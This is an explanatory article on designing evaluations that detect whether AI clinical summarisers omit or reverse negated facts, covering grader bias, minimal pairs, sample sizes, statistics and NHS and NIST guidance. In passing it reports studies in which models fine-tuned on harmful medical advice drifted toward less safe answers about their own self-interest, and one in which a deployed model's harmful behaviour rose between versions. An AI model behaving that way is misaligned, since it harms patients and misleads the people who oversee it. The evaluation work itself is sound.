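A detector has to know which facts matter, or it will complain about every trivial detail that a summary leaves out. Fox and colleagues had a model apply a written rubric. *CARE* (2026) has LLM judges score how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it. *OmitEHR* learns importance from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use:

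1. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with the clinicians' summaries of those admissions, and marked which ones the summaries reflected. About 36% were reflected at least indirectly.
2. A much smaller model learned to predict those marks from each sentence and its place in the record.
3. Given a new AI-written summary, the small model ranks every sentence in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100.
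4. A language model checks those 100 against the summary and flags the ones it doesn't cover.

Given one sentence that a clinician's summary reflected and one that it didn't, the small model ranked them correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GPT-5-mini with a prompt. This comparison favours the small model, because GPT-5-mini's own marks were the answer key and the small model had trained on similar marks. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 85.7% to the small model's 82.0%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

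The system's clearer advantages are its low cost and the quality of its flags. Checking a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence. At least one of two clinicians confirmed 56.4% of the omissions that the system ranked highest, compared with 33.2% for the more expensive method. Both clinicians agreed on only 28.4% of the system's flags and 6.8% of the other method's. Nobody read the full records to count what the system missed. Its top 100 sentences included just 52% of the sentences reflected in the clinicians' summaries, partly because a typical admission has more than 200 such sentences.

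### Would learned importance undervalue denials?

It probably would for some denials, though the paper doesn't report results by polarity. Its example of a sentence that a summary can ignore is "All other systems reviewed and are negative." Clinicians are right to leave that out. But medical notes contain many such sentences, and they share much of their wording with denials that matter, such as "CT negative for bleeding". Wording alone is a useful predictor in this task, as a simple model that used only vocabulary ranked 76.7% of sentence pairs correctly.

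Suppose clinicians carry over 5 of every 100 denials into their summaries. A model that can't identify the five that matter will give all 100 a low score, and the decisive one may not rank in the top 100 for checking. The other sentences in the record could help identify it, but in these tests, including them in the input improved the model's ranking by only 0.3 percentage points.

Clinicians also leave out different facts depending on which section they are writing. *OmitEHR* uses the discharge summary's narrative of the hospital stay as training data. A clinician may leave "not allergic to penicillin" out of that narrative because the same document lists allergies in another section. A detector trained on these narratives could then pass a stand-alone summary that omits the fact entirely.

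A written rubric can help keep denials from being overlooked by mentioning them explicitly. In the rubric that Fox and colleagues used, a missing denial counts as critical if a treatment decision depends on it, as when a doctor treats chest pain as a strained muscle because the patient denies symptoms of a heart problem. But people don't reliably think of these facts unprompted. When the team compared its automatic fact lists with human-written ones for 30 consultations, it found 13 important facts missing from the human lists, mostly pertinent negatives and advice on when to seek help.

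*OmitEHR* could also miss a reversal. Its coverage check labels each fact by whether the summary states it, contains something related, or contains nothing related, and flags only the last case. If the note says "not allergic to penicillin" and the summary says "allergic to penicillin", the obvious label is "related", so the system would treat the fact as covered.

### Planting losses to test the grader

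A grader that handles the two polarities differently can create a recall asymmetry or hide one. The share of facts that it reports as lost depends on three things:

**reported loss = detection × true loss + false alarms × (1 − true loss)**

Detection is the share of real losses that the grader reports, and false alarms are the share of intact facts that it wrongly reports. Take an invented model that loses exactly 20% of negated facts and 20% of affirmed ones, so its true asymmetry is zero, and two invented graders:

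| | Detection | False alarms | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A, negated facts | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| Grader A, affirmed facts | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Grader B, negated facts | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Grader B, affirmed facts | 80% | 5% | 20% |

Both graders report asymmetries that come from their own errors rather than from the model. Grader A fails to detect missing denials and reports an asymmetry of −8 points, which makes the model look especially good at keeping denials. Grader B is biased against negated text, as were the models that Seo and colleagues tested, and reports +20 points.

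A tester can find out by planting errors in texts where the right answer is known. From the same set of notes, the tester would make separate copies with a denial removed, an affirmed fact removed, a denial reversed and an affirmed fact reversed, and keep some notes intact to measure false alarms. The tester then needs to calculate the grader's detection and false-alarm rates separately for denials and affirmed facts, because a high overall score could hide either of the faults in the table.

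Once those rates are known, the tester can correct for them:

**true loss = (reported loss − false alarms) ÷ (detection − false alarms)**

For Grader B's negated facts, the correction gives (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20, which is the true figure. The correction is useless for a grader that flags good and bad text at nearly the same rate. Llama-3-8B flagged 70.3% of the false negated texts and failed to clear 69.0% of the true ones. With a gap that small, a one-point error in the reported loss would move the estimate by about 75 points.

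Creating a test omission takes more care than deleting a sentence. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. In many of the others, part of the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A grader is right not to flag a fact as missing when it is still there, so a tester who doesn't check for remaining traces will underrate the grader.

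Fox and colleagues' two methods also raised more false alarms on real notes than on notes with planted losses. On 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, the false-alarm rates rose from 2.7% to 22.4% and from 6.2% to 44.2%, though some of those alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier audit had missed. Resetting the single prompt's cut-off on the real notes lowered its false-alarm rate to 5.2%, and at that setting it caught 32.2% of the omissions. So even when a grader passes on planted losses, a clinician still needs to check a sample of its verdicts on real summaries, including summaries it cleared.

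## What test would reveal the asymmetry before deployment?

Testers can give the finished product two versions of the same document, one that affirms a fact and one that denies it, and count how often the product loses each. They need hundreds or thousands of facts, because a usable product loses few of them. They also need to choose the facts carefully, because a good summary should keep some denials and drop others. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a current product, and the closest official guidance doesn't recommend one.

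### Writing the pairs

Each fact needs a minimal pair whose wordings are about equally long, such as "reports a penicillin allergy" and "denies a penicillin allergy."

Importance is harder to match than length. A real penicillin allergy matters more to most readers than the absence of one, so a sensible summary will keep "allergic" more often than "not allergic". A test built only from such facts would find a recall asymmetry in a very good doctor. The tester therefore also needs facts whose denial is the alarming version:

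| | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| The denial is reassuring | "Allergic to penicillin" | "Not allergic to penicillin" |
| The denial is alarming | "Took her insulin" | "Did not take her insulin" |

If the model drops "not allergic to penicillin" but reliably keeps "did not take her insulin", it is omitting facts mainly because they are reassuring, not because they are negated. If it drops both more often than their affirmative versions, negation is a more likely cause. Clinicians should rate the importance of every version before anyone runs the test, and the main comparison should use equal numbers of reassuring and worrying negated facts.

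The tester then writes each document twice, negating half of the facts in one version and the other half in the other:

| Place in the note | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not allergic to penicillin | Allergic to penicillin |
| 2 | Scan showed bleeding | Scan showed no bleeding |
| 3 | Did not take her insulin | Took her insulin |
| 4 | Can move her left arm | Cannot move her left arm |

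Every fact keeps its place and serves as its own control. Capuano and colleagues swapped their yes/no questions across versions for the same reason.

Negating half of the facts at a time, instead of all of them, also reduces the effect of chance differences between summaries. If the model happens to write a very short summary of version A, it loses more negated facts in places 1 and 3 and more affirmed facts in places 2 and 4, and the two effects roughly cancel. A fact's neighbours change polarity as well, so the tester should choose the halves at random for each document. Otherwise the effect of a fact's own polarity could be confused with the effect of the polarity of the line above it.

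Somebody has to check both versions for contradictions, such as "Scan showed bleeding" next to a plan to send the patient home that afternoon. Each fact should appear only once, so that a model can't drop it in one place and keep it in another. The patients should be invented, so that the model can't have learned about them in training.

### Making the test hard enough

If a product keeps nearly every fact in the test documents, it will lose too few to show whether it loses negated facts more often than affirmed ones (a ceiling effect). Testers should therefore make the pilot documents harder until the product starts to lose affirmed facts too, perhaps one in twenty or thirty.

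| What to vary | Range |
|---|---|
| Form of negation | "not", "no", "never", "denies", "without", "negative for", "except" |
| Length | One page, up to the longest record the product will handle |
| Facts per document | 10 to 100 |
| Place in the document | Beginning, middle, end |
| Surrounding text | Unrelated prose, or a list of similar findings with mixed polarity |

The test also needs to vary the wording of the prompt, because a test with a single prompt might measure a quirk of that prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the prompt, with the same model and the same false statement, could change how often the model relied on memorised facts by up to 95 percentage points.

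A test on deliberately hard documents can reveal whether an asymmetry exists, but not how often the product will lose facts in use. To measure that, and to see whether the asymmetry is big enough to matter, the tester needs a second set of documents that resemble real records in length and density. Results for the two sets should be reported separately.

The tester shouldn't reuse the pilot documents in the final test. Tuning a test on the same items that produce the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final measurement, but adds that the number of items matters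 more than the percentages. The final set would have to be large to measure rare losses.

A tester who tries seven forms of negation and keeps the one with the biggest gap should expect that gap to shrink on new items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives an example from small models trained on harmful medical advice. Kaplan measured how the models' answers to unrelated questions changed, and a preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 percentage points in one kind of good behaviour. Kaplan chose that behaviour for further study partly because the drop was so clear, wrote new questions for it, and found a drop of 12 points.

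### Three tasks

Every document should go through three tasks:

1. Free recall, where the prompt asks for everything the document states about the patient.
2. Direct questions, such as "Is she allergic to penicillin?"
3. The product's real task, with its real prompt, such as writing a discharge summary.

The direct questions should come after the free recall or in a separate conversation, since they would remind the model of the facts. If every question has the form "Is she allergic to…?", a model that tends to answer "no" will look excellent at keeping denials. Half of the questions should therefore have the form "Does the note rule out a penicillin allergy?", so that "yes" is the right answer for the denied version.

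Running all three tasks helps to locate a problem:

| Free recall | Direct question | Real task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Correct | Omitted | The model can still find the fact but doesn't select it |
| Omitted or reversed | Wrong | Omitted or reversed | The model misread the fact or has no access to it |
| Kept | Correct | Omitted | The product's prompt or template leaves it out |
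| Kept | Wrong | Kept | The model mishandles the question |

A hospital might fix the third problem in an afternoon by adding an allergy section to the template. That wouldn't help with the second problem, which might need a different model, or a software change if a search or an earlier summary had already dropped the fact.

### Telling a denial apart from an earlier "no"

A model could lose a fact because the note states it in the negative or because the model answered "no" about it earlier in the conversation, and the two usually occur together. For example, if the note says a patient has no penicillin allergy and a nurse asks whether the patient has one, the answer is "no".

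The same pair of questions can separate them:

| | The right answer is "yes" | The right answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Note: "Allergic to penicillin" | "Is she allergic to penicillin?" | "Does the note rule out a penicillin allergy?" |
| Note: "Not allergic to penicillin" | "Does the note rule out a penicillin allergy?" | "Is she allergic to penicillin?" |

The tester asks the model one of these questions, gives it an unrelated task, and then asks for free recall. In an invented example, the model loses 4% and 6% of the facts in the top row and 8% and 10% in the bottom row. A denial in the note then raises the loss rate by four percentage points whatever the model answered, and answering "no" raises it by two points whatever the note contained. A model could show only one of these effects.

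Some conversations should skip the question, to provide a baseline. "Rule out" is itself a negative phrase, so the test needs a few wordings. The tester should report results for all the conversations as well as for those where the model answered correctly. Dropping the wrong answers may remove different numbers of hard facts from the four groups, which could create a difference or hide one.

### Scoring what happened to each fact

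Each fact gets one of four scores:

| Score | Note: "Not allergic to penicillin" | Note: "Allergic to penicillin" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "No penicillin allergy" | "Penicillin allergy" |
| Omitted | Penicillin isn't mentioned | Penicillin isn't mentioned |
| Reversed | "Allergic to penicillin" | "No penicillin allergy" |
| Made vague | "Allergies discussed" | "Possible drug sensitivities" |

Vague wording needs its own score because it can hide a loss. A hurried scorer might count "allergies discussed" as kept because it looks complete, although a doctor couldn't use it to decide what to prescribe. The tester should decide before the test whether a vague fact counts as lost.

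Some outputs add claims that the source doesn't contain. If the note denies only a penicillin allergy and the summary reads "no known drug allergies", the summary keeps the penicillin fact but also denies every other drug allergy. The tester should score the fact as kept and count the invented denial separately.

A scorer who knows what the note contains may read that into an ambiguous summary. To avoid this, the scorer could see only the summary and record what it states about penicillin: an allergy, no allergy, something unclear, or nothing. Software would then compare that record with the version of the note that the model received. Hiding the note also gives a language model scorer less chance to favour one polarity. It could still misread a "not" in the summary, so the tester would have to check it against planted errors.

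### How many facts it takes

Suppose a product loses 5% of negated facts and 3% of affirmed ones. A standard formula gives the number of facts needed to detect that difference:

**facts per condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two loss rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 80% power and a 5% significance level. With these, the test should detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, and should report a difference only one time in twenty when there is none.

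With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.03, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 facts per condition. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of facts needed.

The formula assumes that the facts are independent, and facts in the same document aren't. If the model cuts a summary short, it may lose several at once. The adjustment for this is:

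**inflation = 1 + (facts per document − 1) × correlation**

A correlation of 0 means that losing one fact makes the model no more likely to lose another in the same document, and a correlation of 1 means that it loses all of them or none. With 20 facts per document, even a correlation of 0.05 gives an inflation of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the test needs about 2,900 facts per condition.

Treating related questions as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to stray by chance, was three times as large once the calculation allowed for questions that shared a passage.

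Comparing each fact with itself reduces the number again. The calculation for pairs depends on d, the share of facts that the model loses in exactly one of the two versions:

**pairs = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Some facts are easy to lose in either form, perhaps because they appear in the middle of a long list. Suppose the model loses 2% of the facts in both versions, 3% only when negated, and 1% only when affirmed. The loss rates are still 5% and 3%, but d is 4%, so the test needs about 780 pairs instead of 1,500.

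| Design | Facts needed | Documents to process, at 20 facts each |
|---|---|---|
| Different facts in each condition, all independent | 1,500 per condition | – |
| Different facts in each condition, correlation 0.05 | 2,900 per condition | 294 |
| Same facts in both versions, all independent | 780 pairs | – |
| Same facts in both versions, correlation 0.05 | 1,500 pairs | 152 (76 documents, two versions each) |

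Pairing cuts the work almost in half. The last row is probably an overestimate, because swapping half of the facts at a time cancels some of what a document's facts have in common. But the reduction from pairing depends on the model losing many of the same facts in both versions. If its losses in the two versions were unrelated, d would be 7.7% and the test would need 1,500 independent pairs, so pairing would have no advantage over using different facts. A pilot can estimate both d and the correlation. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing models, does this kind of calculation, with a simulation for items whose results are linked.

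Running the same documents repeatedly is an easy way to get more data, but writing new ones helps more. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest came from which questions were in the test. Similarly, ten summaries of one patient's note give a good estimate for that note but little information about the next patient's. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to make results steadier. A product that runs at a temperature of 0.7 should be tested at 0.7.

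Seven forms of negation, three document lengths and three tasks make 63 comparisons. At the 5% level, about three would look significant even if polarity made no difference. The tester should name one main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons. *evalci* can also make this correction.

### A worked result

Suppose a hospital tests a summariser on 40 documents with 20 facts each, so 800 pairs. These counts are invented:

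| | Lost when affirmed | Kept when affirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost when negated | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Kept when negated | 8 | 752 | 760 |
| Total | 24 | 776 | 800 |

The model lost 40 negated facts (5%) and 24 affirmed ones (3%), a recall asymmetry of two percentage points. Evidence on whether polarity matters comes only from the 32 discordant facts, which the model lost in one version but not the other. The other 768 fared the same in both. Of the 32, the model lost 24 only when negated and 8 only when affirmed. If polarity made no difference, the split should be about even, and the probability of one at least this uneven in either direction would be 0.7% by McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs.

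An interval is more useful than that probability because it shows how large the asymmetry could be. If the facts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4 points. With the same correlation of 0.05, it widens to 0.1 to 3.9 points, and the probability rises from 0.7% to about 4%. The hospital has only just detected an asymmetry and can't tell whether it is trivial or serious.

In practice nobody knows the correlation exactly, so resampling is a safer way to get the interval. A computer draws 40 documents at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the asymmetry. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to take a whole document, with all its facts in both versions. Kaplan resampled this way because each question had six rewordings that weren't independent.

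A mixed-effects model can do more. It estimates the effect of polarity while allowing some documents and some facts to be harder than others:

**log-odds of losing a fact = baseline + polarity effect + document's difficulty + fact's difficulty**

The polarity effect applies only when the fact is negated. The tester can add terms to the statistical model for the form of negation, the length of the document and the fact's place in it. The tester can then find out whether "denies" is riskier than "not" without splitting the data into tiny groups. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, argues for such models and tests them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The statistical models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions.

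NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A hospital needs to know the second, because the test's 40 patients are invented and the hospital cares about next year's real ones. The interval for this second accuracy is wider, and treating the documents as a sample from a larger population gives the right width.

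The output of a mixed-effects model is easy to misread because its effects are in log-odds. A polarity effect of 0.53 multiplies the odds of loss by 1.7, which raises a 3% chance of loss to 5% but a 30% chance to 42%. The tester should convert the effect back into percentage points at the product's actual loss rate. With only 32 discordant facts, a model with many terms may also give unstable estimates, in which case the resampled interval is more reliable.

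### "No significant difference" is not a pass

A supplier could run a small test, find nothing, and report that the product treats denials and affirmations alike. Compare two invented results, which ignore clustering for simplicity:

| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lost only when negated | 6 | 60 |
| Lost only when affirmed | 2 | 30 |
| Recall asymmetry | +4.0 points | +0.3 points |
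| p-value | .29 | .002 |
| 90% interval | −0.6 to +8.6 points | +0.1 to +0.5 points |

The small test found no significant difference, but its results are compatible with losing an extra one in twelve denials. Few hospitals would care about the highly significant difference found in the large test, so a buyer who judged the two products by significance alone would choose the wrong one.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the product has a problem unless the data show otherwise. The hospital first sets a margin, the largest asymmetry it would accept. The product passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the asymmetry lies inside that margin. The interval is 90% because the method checks each end separately at the 5% level. With a margin of one point either way, the product passes the large test but not the small one.

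The margin should depend on how much harm lost facts would do. Suppose the hospital summarises 10,000 notes a year, each with one denial that a treatment depends on, and its staff catch 90% of the denials that go missing. If the hospital will accept at most ten extra uncaught losses a year, the product can lose at most 100 extra denials in 10,000, a margin of one percentage point. Reversals should have a separate margin, which should be much tighter for those that turn a real allergy into a denied one.

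Setting the margin after seeing the results defeats the purpose, because almost any product passes if the margin is wide enough. Kaplan used five percentage points as a reference for "no effect" but says that it wasn't fixed before the measurements. That margin may be fine for studying how a model's behaviour drifts, but for drug allergies it would let through 500 extra lost denials in 10,000.

A tight margin requires many pairs. If a product really loses 3% of both kinds of fact, with the same overlap between versions as before, the test would need about 2,500 pairs to give the product an 80% chance of passing a one-point margin, or 4,900 with 20 facts per document and a within-document correlation of 0.05. A hospital that can't test that many pairs still knows how large an asymmetry its own test would have missed.

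The margin also can't be the only requirement, since a product that loses a third of all facts, negated or not, has no asymmetry. The hospital needs a limit on each loss rate too, and the limit for dangerous reversals will be very low. Even if a model makes no reversals in 300 independent facts, its true reversal rate could be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 facts with no reversals.

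### Testing the whole product, and testing it again

The test documents should enter the system where real records do, so that the test includes any search step, compaction or template. The scorer should read the same text the doctor will.

A test can also miss failures if its settings differ from those of the deployed product. For one of Kaplan's models, three quarters of the added training data was harmful advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, it gave the safe answer to questions about its own self-interest about as often as a model trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. The study didn't involve negation, but the same problem applies here. If a hospital turns reasoning down to save money, a test with reasoning on doesn't show how the product its doctors use will behave.

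Two checks show whether the test itself works. The first is to run version A of every document twice and compare the two runs, whose true difference is zero. Kaplan did the same with questions, having every model answer each one twice. Across 40 configurations, the interval for the self-interest questions wrongly excluded zero in two cases, about as many as expected by chance. The second check is to delete a random 5% of the denials from the finished summaries and confirm that the reported asymmetry rises by about five percentage points.

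Versions A and B should also run in the same session, in mixed order. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores varied by up to about three points between server instances. If all the A documents ran on Monday and all the B documents on Thursday, a variation of that size could hide the difference between a fact's two versions.

A pass applies only to the version tested. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, template or search system changes. It won't always know when the model has changed, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Repeating the test on a schedule would catch some unannounced changes.

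Each new version should meet the same margins and ceilings as the old one. Testing instead for a change in the asymmetry since the last version could take about twice as many pairs, because it compares two uncertain numbers. The test documents should stay private so that later models can't train on them.

### What the official guidance covers

Current guidance supports most of these steps individually. The International Network tells evaluators to calculate how many items they need, run each item several times, check automatic graders against human judgment, report uncertainty, and record the model version and settings. It also recommends testing under conditions close to real use, and mentions worst-case statistics for assessing risk. In a polarity test, a worst-case statistic would be the score on the form of negation the model handles worst, reported alongside the average.

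None of the guide's recommendations mentions negation or polarity. The closest is a general instruction to identify the components of what a test measures and measure each separately. An evaluator who wants to know whether a product "keeps the facts" could reasonably treat affirmed and negated facts as two components, but nothing in the guide would prompt them to do so. The guide also covers only existing tests, and a hospital would have to build a new one here.

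The guide builds on a voluntary NIST draft with advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, and NIST took comments until the end of March. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that organisations can adapt to their own uses when assessing the real-world impact of AI systems. A hospital could add a polarity test to the framework.

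For AI scribes in England, the most relevant document is NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. It tells buyers to ask suppliers for evidence of accuracy, including error and omission rates checked by clinicians or other prospective users. It also tells hospitals to audit notes after deployment and to collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. It doesn't tell anyone to report these rates separately for negated and affirmed facts. A hospital can't assume that somebody else has checked this, because suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their entries are complete.

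A buyer can still start by asking the supplier what share of denied facts the product omitted in testing, what share it reversed, and what the same two shares were for affirmed facts. The buyer should also ask how many facts and documents the supplier tested, because a test of only 100 pairs could find no difference even if one exists.
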